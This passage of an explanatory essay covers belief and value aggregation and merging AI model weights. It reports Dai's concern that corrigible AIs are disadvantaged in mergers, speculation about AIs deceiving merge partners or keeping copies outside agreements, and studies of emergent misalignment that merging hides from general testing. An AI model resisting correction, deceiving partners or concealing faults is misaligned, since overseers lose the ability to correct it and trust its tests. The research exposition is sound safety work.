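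Vaguer beliefs help only a little. Suppose A takes every probability from 0.3 to 0.6 seriously, B takes every probability from 0.5 to 0.8 seriously, and each prefers an option only if it is better on all of them. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a group can respect both members' preferences if it uses probabilities from the overlap, here 0.5 to 0.6. But Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers agents that also find some probabilities more plausible than others. Unless all the members share a most plausible probability, the group must then ignore someone's preferences, even if the members differ only slightly.

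### Agreeing for opposite reasons

These theorems all assume that a group should respect every unanimous preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, question this with the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which would kill him. If each is 90% sure that he will win, the duel has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 for each, so both prefer it to no duel.

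The two men agree to duel only because their beliefs contradict each other. Each must think his chance of winning is above 5/6, and they can't both be right. The duel will kill one man and please the other, so the average utility is −2 whoever wins. An observer who cares about both men equally can therefore see that the duel is a bad idea without knowing who is the better shot.

Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity. In his own example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some dislike the country's traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it. Others love it and expect the bridge to leave it alone while making life a little more convenient. Mongin argues that a preference carries no authority without the reasons behind it. Here the reasons conflict, so they give an outsider no more reason to build the bridge than not to.

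Gilboa and his coauthors say only that society can't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel. The argument doesn't show that anyone should stop the duel or the bridge. People may also have a right to make their own mistakes, but this matters less for two instances that a company runs for its own purposes. The company bears the consequences whichever instance is right, so it has little reason to follow a joint recommendation that depends on both instances being right about approval.

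The impossibility disappears if we set spurious unanimity aside. Gilboa and colleagues require the group to respect unanimous indifference only between options whose outcome probabilities all members agree on. They prove that the group meets this condition exactly when its probabilities and utilities are each a linear combination of the members'. The separate averaging that led to plan 2 is therefore acceptable, and the theorem is a new argument for the linear pool.

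That argument weakens when the members have private evidence. In a case modelled on one in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, three horses are equally likely to win a race. One person learns that horse 1 lost, and another learns that horse 2 lost. Both now give horse 3 a probability of 1/2, so both are indifferent between winning a dollar if horse 3 won and winning a dollar if it didn't. The restricted principle makes the group indifferent too, although the two pieces of evidence together prove that horse 3 won. The geometric pool correctly gives horse 3 a probability of 1, because each person rules out one of the other horses. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this problem as "complementary ignorance", a term from Mongin and Pivato.

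In another case no pooling formula helps. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, put it back, and estimate the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who draws a white ball reports 0.1, since the other ball would have to be white too. If both report 0.1, both drew white balls and the number is certainly even. Mongin uses a version of this example to argue that even agreement on probabilities isn't always binding. An observer has to work out what each person saw, as in the supra-Bayesian method described earlier.

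### Would two AIs agree to merge?

In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that AIs with different goals might prefer merging to trading. They would build a third AI that uses an average of their priors and maximizes a weighted average of their utilities, then give it all their information and assets. This is different from averaging two networks' weights. Traders have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts, whereas merging AIs need to check the new AI only once, while they build it. Dai thought a whole society of AIs might merge into one for this reason.

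Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), he described two cases in which rational AIs would refuse such a merger. In the first, one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. A merged AI that adds up these utilities will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed. If the paperclip goal has a 0.90 chance of success and the staple goal has a 0.89 chance, the merged AI will never try to make staples, so the staple AI won't agree to the merger.

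The staple AI might accept a coin toss between the two goals. But an agent that maximizes expected utility can't value a coin toss more than both of its possible results, so the merged AI would have no reason to toss the coin. This seems fairly easy to solve, because the original AIs could toss the coin themselves and then build an AI with the winning goal.

The second case depends on beliefs. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Both assign a utility of 3 to the contents and a utility of 2 to the best other use of the dollar. Because their priors differ, they guess different combinations, and each is 90% sure that its own guess is right.

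| | Chance that a guess is right | Expected utility of trying it | Utility of keeping the dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate AIs, each judging its own guess | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Merged AI with averaged priors | 0.45 | 1.35 | 2 |

The separate AIs would each try its own guess, but the merged AI would try neither. The separate AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge. Dai concluded that AIs that represent groups might not follow standard decision theory, and that we may need a broader idea of rationality.

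However, the safe is also a case of spurious unanimity. Both AIs refuse the merger only because each expects the other to be wrong. Only one combination can be right, so at least one AI is badly overconfident. The merged AI's caution looks sensible to an observer with no reason to favour either guess. If the AIs could show each other why they chose their guesses, they might no longer want to refuse.

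Dai still expected merging to be important. In 2019 he argued that AIs would probably coordinate more easily than people do, for example by combining their utility functions in a way that each could verify. If so, AIs might not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and people could not count on such laws to protect them too. He also worried that an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put it at a disadvantage.

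One objection is that an AI may have no explicit utility function to combine. A neural network's goals may be spread through its weights in a form nobody can write down. Dai replied that the AIs could find the parts of each network that encode its goals and build a successor that optimizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Some networks might mix their goals too thoroughly with everything else for this to work, but he expected networks with separable goals to be nearly as intelligent and to outcompete them by cooperating better.

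The reply assumes that AIs can find and check those parts, which is a strong assumption. An AI might also show a partner false code or leave a copy of itself outside the agreement. Even AIs that could verify everything would have to bargain over the weights.

### Giving more weight to the better predictor

Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI safety, found what an agreement between parties with different beliefs has to look like if it leaves no gains unclaimed. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who build a machine to act for them. A policy for the machine is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, where each party judges by its own beliefs. Critch proves that such a machine must do two things:

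1. When it estimates how much an action would benefit a party, it uses that party's own beliefs, updated on what the machine has observed.
2. After each observation, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to that observation.

Suppose the parties start with equal weights. The first gives an event a probability of 0.9, the second gives it 0.3, and the event occurs. Multiplying each party's weight by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.60, gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the event had not occurred, the products would have been 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the new weights 0.125 and 0.875.

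Both parties like this arrangement because each expects an average weight of about 0.69. For the first, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, and for the second it is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875. The two weights always add up to 1, so these expectations can't both be realistic.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the result with a cake. Alice and Bob each assign a utility of 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Their robot could give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting the cake.

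A robot with fixed weights can't do this. Once it has seen the cake, the colour doesn't affect anyone's utility, so (apart from ties) it will always split the cake or always give it to the same person, whether the cake is red or green. Critch's robot starts with equal weights and moves to weights of 0.9 and 0.1 when it sees a red cake. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 20.

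The proof treats the machine's situation as if someone had tossed a coin before it started. If the coin landed heads, the world works as the first party believes and the first party's utilities are the right ones to pursue, and if it landed tails, the same holds for the second party. The machine never learns the result, but every observation is evidence about it, and the weights are the machine's probabilities for heads and tails.

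The parties can become a single agent that maximizes expected utility, but its values depend on what it learns. This violates Hylland and Zeckhauser's first condition, that beliefs and values stay separate. If the parties share beliefs, every observation multiplies both parties' weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights never changes and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

### Should influence follow predictive success?

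The case for shifting the weights is that both parties would choose it in advance. Critch and Russell hope that countries offered more attractive terms will share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) develops the result further.

But good predictions are not evidence of good values. A variant might forecast drug approvals very well but care nothing about side effects, and under Critch's rule its values would gain influence with every correct forecast. Just five events like the one above would reduce the worse predictor's weight to 0.4%. Critch suggests that an agent built this way might feel as if it were discovering moral truths by observing the world, although he notes that many people would call this a confusion of "is" with "ought".

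The objection to the duel also applies to the parties' agreement. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) point out that trade based on different tastes is usually good, since tastes can't be wrong, but trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken. They would count a unanimous preference as an improvement only if some single set of beliefs could make the choice attractive to everyone. The cake bet fails this test because Alice gains from it only if the chance of a red cake is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3.

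Critch's theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. Copies of one model will rarely meet this assumption, and they should usually exchange evidence instead of betting on the outcome. Critch lists this exchange of information as an open problem, along with the incentive to misreport beliefs. The theorem better suits model variants whose priors stay different, or AIs that serve different owners.

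Pareto optimality also doesn't make an agreement fair. A machine that serves only the first party is Pareto-optimal, so the parties still have to bargain over the starting weights. Each will compare the deal with what it could get alone. A party that loses almost all its influence after a run of bad predictions will be tempted to break the agreement.

A company that owns all its instances can give more weight to the forecasts of instances that predict well while keeping the weights on values fixed. It will then pass up some options that every instance prefers, like plan 1 in the charity example. That seems a minor drawback for a company that doesn't want its goals to depend on which instance forecasts best.

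### When can every member gain?

Lee and colleagues also ask when every member of a group benefits from joining it. In their theory, an agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because language models are trained to maximize log-probability. The group's distribution is the geometric pool of its members' distributions. A member gains if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

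The theory uses one set of numbers for both beliefs and values, while the other work in this section keeps them separate. Using one set makes sense for an agent's choice of what to write or do, since a model that favours an action gives it a high probability. It makes less sense for forecasts, because an instance can give a probability of 0.7 that the regulator will refuse without favouring refusal.

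With only two outcomes, two agents that assign different probabilities can't both gain. Suppose one agent gives an outcome a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.3. The first gains only if the group's probability is above 0.8, and the second only if it is below 0.3. The pooled probability always lies between the two, at 0.57 with equal weights, so both agents lose.

With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. Suppose two agents have the same favourite outcome but different second choices, and each gives the other's second choice a probability of only 0.001. The table shows the first agent's expected utility under three distributions, and the second agent's results are symmetric.

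| Distribution | Shared favourite | First agent's second choice | Second agent's second choice | First agent's expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First agent alone | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | −0.62 |
| Geometric pool | 0.953 | 0.0235 | 0.0235 | −0.53 |
| Linear pool | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | −1.47 |

In the geometric pool, each agent nearly rules out the other's second choice, and most of the probability that choice loses moves to the outcome they both like best. The linear pool gives each agent's least favourite outcome a 15% chance. Lee and colleagues prove that under linear pooling no group can make one member better off without making another worse off, however many outcomes there are. They compare linear pooling to letting a randomly chosen member decide.

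Geometric pooling doesn't always work either. For any group size, some sets of agents will have at least one member who ends up worse off, whatever positive weights are chosen. Slightly altered copies of one agent can't all gain from combining, so under this theory, near-identical instances have no reason to form a group. When an agent made of several parts gains from joining a larger group, some of its parts may still lose. For example, a company might benefit from an alliance that works against the values of one of its own variants.

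Lee and colleagues also apply the theory to the parts of a single model. Suppose a developer strengthens a helpful persona while keeping the model's overall behaviour close to what it was. If the other components that agree with the helpful persona keep their weight, at least one component that opposes it must gain weight. Lee and colleagues connect this to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful can make hostile behaviour easier to bring out. The proof concerns components of a probability distribution, and Lee and colleagues caution that these need not match any identifiable persona or circuit inside a real model.

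## What happens to a model's values when its weights are merged with another's?

Agents that negotiate a merger can refuse a bad deal, but when a company averages the weights of two variants, neither variant can negotiate or refuse. Nobody specifies the merged model's values in advance, so the company has to test the model to find out what they are.

Researchers measure a model's values as stable patterns in what it refuses, recommends and prefers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether models' choices fit a consistent utility function and found that more capable models were more coherent. But the patterns depend partly on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices as bare questions and as part of tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The models' broad ranking of 50 outcomes held steady, but their exchange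 rates, such as how many lives in one region they treated as equal to one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. A fair comparison of a merged model with its parents therefore uses the same prompts for all of them, and even then the result may not hold for other tasks.

### Shared faults survive

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested how merging affects emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow training. They used two variants of one base model, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. Both also gave harmful answers to general questions, such as what they would do if they ruled the world. Zhou and Rodolà merged the two variants with each other, and separately merged the medical variant with a harmless one trained on an unrelated task. Another language model judged the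 answers.

The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained after merging. When both parents were misaligned, 100% is the weighted average of their rates of harmful answers. When the medical variant was merged with the harmless partner, 100% is the medical variant's original rate.

| Partner's share | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner |
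| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

When both parents were misaligned, the merged model kept 83–96% of the misaligned behaviour at every mixing ratio tested, even though the parents had learned it from different data. Merging similarly preserves facts that both parents have learned.

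When the partner is harmless, the behaviour fades much faster than the variant's share of the merge. A merge that is 60% medical variant keeps no more than 10% of the variant's broad misalignment. The linear approximation used earlier for beliefs predicts a similar drop. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time and the variant 30% of the time. Keeping 60% of the variant's shift in log-odds gives a rate of 3.7%, about an eighth of the variant's rate. If both parents had made the same shift, the rate would stay at 30%.

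In these merges, Zhou and Rodolà scaled the partner's update to the same size as the misaligned one. Without this scaling, one harmless partner was so strong that a share of 0.1 removed the harmful behaviour entirely.

### The warning sign fades first

The medical variant learned to give bad medical advice in training and also became broadly misaligned. When the harmless partner's share was 0.4, the merged Qwen model kept 37% of the bad medical advice and 10% of the broad misalignment. Across four misaligned variants and seven shares, the fault learned in training survived clearly better than the broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons and clearly worse in none.

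A company that merges a suspicious variant with a harmless one may test the merged model with general questions, find nothing wrong and release a model that still gives dangerous medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà warn that such a model looks safer than it is. To catch the problem, the company would need to test it on the subjects each parent was trained on, which the company may not know if it downloaded the parents.

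Zhou and Rodolà attribute the difference to redundancy. When they deleted random parts of a variant's update without merging it, the trained fault again survived better, in all 30 comparisons. Initial strength may also contribute, because a behaviour that starts out stronger loses a smaller share. In the calculation above, a fault that the variant showed 95% of the time would keep 28% of its original rate, while one it showed 30% of the time would keep 12%.

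TIES, a more elaborate merging rule, removed more of both faults than plain averaging did, but it made the remaining medical fault harder to notice. In a separate set of runs on Qwen with a harmless share of 0.3, plain averaging left 34% of the broad misalignment and 50% of the medical fault, while TIES left 8% and 30%.

These results come from small LoRA updates, so merges of full weights might behave differently. Each test set had only eight questions, though the models answered them many times. The judge model agreed with a human on 90% of a sample of 62 answers.

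### What merging can't assemble

Some abilities appear only when one model is trained on two tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà studied this with activation oracles, which are models trained to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. One parent oracle had learned to classify that activity, and the other had learned to answer questions about the instructions of the model being read. A third oracle, trained on both tasks, could sometimes name a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, although none of the oracles had been trained to do this.

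The jointly trained oracle found the word 23.7% of the time, while neither parent exceeded 9.5%. Merges of the two parents scored between 6.2% and 12.6% under every merge rule and coefficient tested. On Qwen3-8B, the best combination of the parents' updates reproduced only 37% of the joint oracle's update, measured by squared size. The missing part was useless on its own, but gradually adding it back raised the score to 23.7%.

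Finding secret words is only one kind of ability, and it isn't a value. But good judgment about when to help and when to refuse might also depend on learning to do both together. If so, merging a very helpful variant with a very cautious one wouldn't produce that judgment.

### Merging as a deliberate compromise

Developers also merge models to balance competing aims, a method that goes back to *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023). Rame and colleagues trained one variant of the same starting model for each reward, then averaged the variants' weights. A reward is a score that training pushes a model to raise, and it often comes from a second model trained on human preferences. A user who cares more about one reward can give its variant a larger merge coefficient without any further training.

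In one test, researchers trained two variants of LLaMA-7B to write news summaries, rewarding one for completeness and the other for factual accuracy. The merged models scored better than a weighted average of their parents' scores. The usual alternative is to train a new model for every weighting of the rewards, but merging gave a similar range of compromises from two training runs. On a measure of how far each method fell short of an ideal result (lower is better), merging scored 0.367 and repeated training 0.340. For summaries of Reddit posts, merging was slightly ahead, with 1.176 against 1.186.

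The theory behind the method covers only users whose preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards, the form Harsanyi's theorem also requires of a group's preferences. It doesn't cover a rule such as "be as helpful as possible, but never fall below this level of safety", which isn't a weighted sum. The theory also assumes that no other model obtainable by the same training would score higher than a merged one on every reward.

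### Is an average of weights an average of values?

Even for weighted sums, averaging the weights can miss the best compromise. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show this with a model that has just two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

first reward = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

second reward = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

| Model | x | y | First reward | Second reward | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
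| Trained on the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Trained on the second reward | 3 | −1 | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Average of the weights | 2 | 0 | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Best for the average reward | 2 | −0.6 | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |

Suppose two parent models are trained on different rewards, and the second reward is four times as sensitive as the first to a weight, y. Averaging the parents' weights puts y halfway between its values in the two models, but the best compromise is closer to the second parent's value. The parents' weights show which value of y is best for each reward, but not how much that reward would fall if y moved away from it.

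Xie and colleagues therefore train each parent on a mixture of the rewards, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In the example, averaging those parents gives y = −0.58, almost the best value. They also tested the method on Llama 2 7B with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and scored the range and quality of the compromises (higher is better). Their method scored 1.24, and rewarded soups scored 1.06. A third method, which kept the models separate and combined their predictions for each token, scored 1.08. In this test, training each parent on both rewards mattered more than the choice between combining weights and combining outputs.

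In *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues tried to balance helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They trained five variants of Llama 3 8B, each on preference data about one or two of these aims, and merged all five. For comparison, they trained single models on a mixture of all the data. The table shows scores from three of their tests, where higher is better.

| Model | Safe answers | Avoiding needless refusals | Honesty |
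| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 91.2 | 27.0 | 53.5 |
| Range of the five parents | 89.8–92.4 | 22.0–58.9 | 53.3–56.0 |
| Plain average of weights | 91.7 | 41.5 | 57.8 |
| Best mixture of data | 92.1 | 50.1 | 55.6 |
| DELLA Ties, an elaborate merge | 88.0 | 70.0 | 54.0 |
| RESM, their own merge | 89.9 | 69.3 | 58.2 |

The plain average stayed within the parents' range on safety and refusals, and was more honest than any parent. So it looks like a compromise between their values, with some benefit from combining models. DELLA Ties refused fewer harmless requests than any parent, but its answers were also less safe than any parent's. The difference in safety is small, but the values of a variant trained for harmlessness would give no reason to accept that tradeoff.

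Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is a good alternative to mixing data. RESM raised the original model's overall score by 15.0%, compared with 10.2% for the best data mixture and 7.4% for the plain average. But most of RESM's advantage comes from the refusal test. On Mistral 7B, the respective gains were only 3.4%, 1.5% and almost nothing. A company that cares most about safe answers would choose the data mixture for Llama.

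### Equal shares, unequal influence

Merging two parent models with equal coefficients doesn't give their values equal influence. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one variant of Gemma 3 1B to grade how harmful medical prompts were on a four-level scale. They trained another to refuse jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and then merged the two with equal coefficients.

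| Model | Correct grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grading variant | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refusing variant | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |

The merged models kept most of the refusals but lost almost all of the ability to distinguish degrees of harm. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the updates. The refusing variant was trained on about 29 times as many examples as the other variant, and its weights changed four to five times as much in every layer. TIES favours large changes, so when the two variants had moved a weight in opposite directions, it used the refusing variant's direction 73.5% of the time.

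The number of training examples doesn't fully explain the result. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing variant on as many examples as the grader, the model merged by plain averaging still graded correctly only 10.5% of the time. One other method did better, at 20.0%, but its merged model refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. The experiment used one very small model, and grading may be fragile partly because it requires answers in an exact form.

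*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers an agent that is unsure which ethical theory is right. Under the philosophical principle of "Proportional Say", each theory's influence depends only on the agent's credence in it, not on the scale of the numbers the theory uses. A merge can violate this principle, because a variant can gain influence simply by training for longer. A developer could first rescale the updates to equal size, which Choudhary and colleagues propose but didn't test.

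Merging can also weaken a model's safety training. Hu and colleagues found that mixing just a tenth of the untuned base model back into an assistant made it much more toxic. Choudhary and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Hammoud and colleagues in which merging one misaligned model with aligned ones made the merged model less safe.

Merging can restore a model's safety if the other model is still safe. Fine-tuning an assistant for a new task, such as medical assistance, often makes it more willing to give harmful responses. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) averaged the assistant's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which often improved task performance while retaining safety. The earlier model had already learned to refuse, unlike the base model that Hu and colleagues used.

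### Merging or voting

A company can instead keep the variants separate and combine their outputs. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) does this with a large general model and several small ones, each trained on texts from a particular community. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) describes how the large model can summarize all the small models' responses, select the most suitable one, or average their probabilities for each token. Running the small models takes extra compute, but not much compared with running a main model with hundreds of billions of weights.

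Suppose ten variants write advice about our drug. One, trained on patients' reports, mentions a rare side effect 99% of the time, while the other nine each mention it 1% of the time. The first row of the table uses the linear approximation.

| Method | Chance that the advice mentions the side effect | What the company can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the weights | 2.5% | one piece of advice |
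| Majority vote | almost 0% | usually a 9–1 split |
| Follow a randomly chosen variant | 10.8% | which variant it followed |
| Mention it if any variant does | 99.1% | which variants mentioned it |

Majority voting disadvantages minority views even more than merging does. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses an example in which Anthropic drew up principles for AI with members of the public, who voted on each statement. The final set contained the statements that most voters supported and left out minority views. Using one model doesn't avoid the problem. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that language models matched people's judgments of moral dilemmas when most people agreed. When people were divided, the models missed much of the variety in their views and relied on a narrower set of values.

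Unlike merging, voting lets the company see the split and choose different rules for different decisions. It might let any variant veto a dangerous request but require a majority for matters of style. Merging fixes one compromise for every decision, and changing it means merging again. Choosing a voting rule is still difficult. By Arrow's theorem, when there are three or more options, the only deterministic rule that respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options without regard to the others is a dictatorship.

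Merging also hides the parent models' disagreement, and comparing their weights may not reveal it. The updates in Choudhary and colleagues' experiment were almost perpendicular, with a similarity of 0.011 on a scale where −1 means opposite and 1 means identical, so a search for directly opposed updates would have found nothing. If the company keeps the parents, it can still ask them the same questions, but then it has to run several models, which merging was supposed to avoid.

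Separate models can also refuse to answer when they disagree. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method for cases where some models are safe but nobody knows which. It works as follows:

1. Pick a model at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of them all, where s is the number of models assumed to be safe.
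4. If the answer fails, try again, and give no answer after R attempts.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. An answer always passes if all three models give it a probability of 0.2. If one model gives a program with a hidden security flaw a probability of 0.3 and the other two each give it 0.01, the program passes only 0.01/0.107 ≈ 9% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Merging has no such guarantee, and a single parent with a large enough update can dominate the merged model.

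The method also has drawbacks for values. It discards an answer that only one model would give, even if that model is the only one to detect a moral problem. Kalai and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because the lone model could also be the malicious one. Even harmless models may assign very different probabilities to the same long answer, so the system may often give no answer. The method also doesn't protect against a fault that all the models share. The medical and financial variants in Zhou and Rodolà's experiment might well approve each other's harmful answers, and the company would see no disagreement to investigate.
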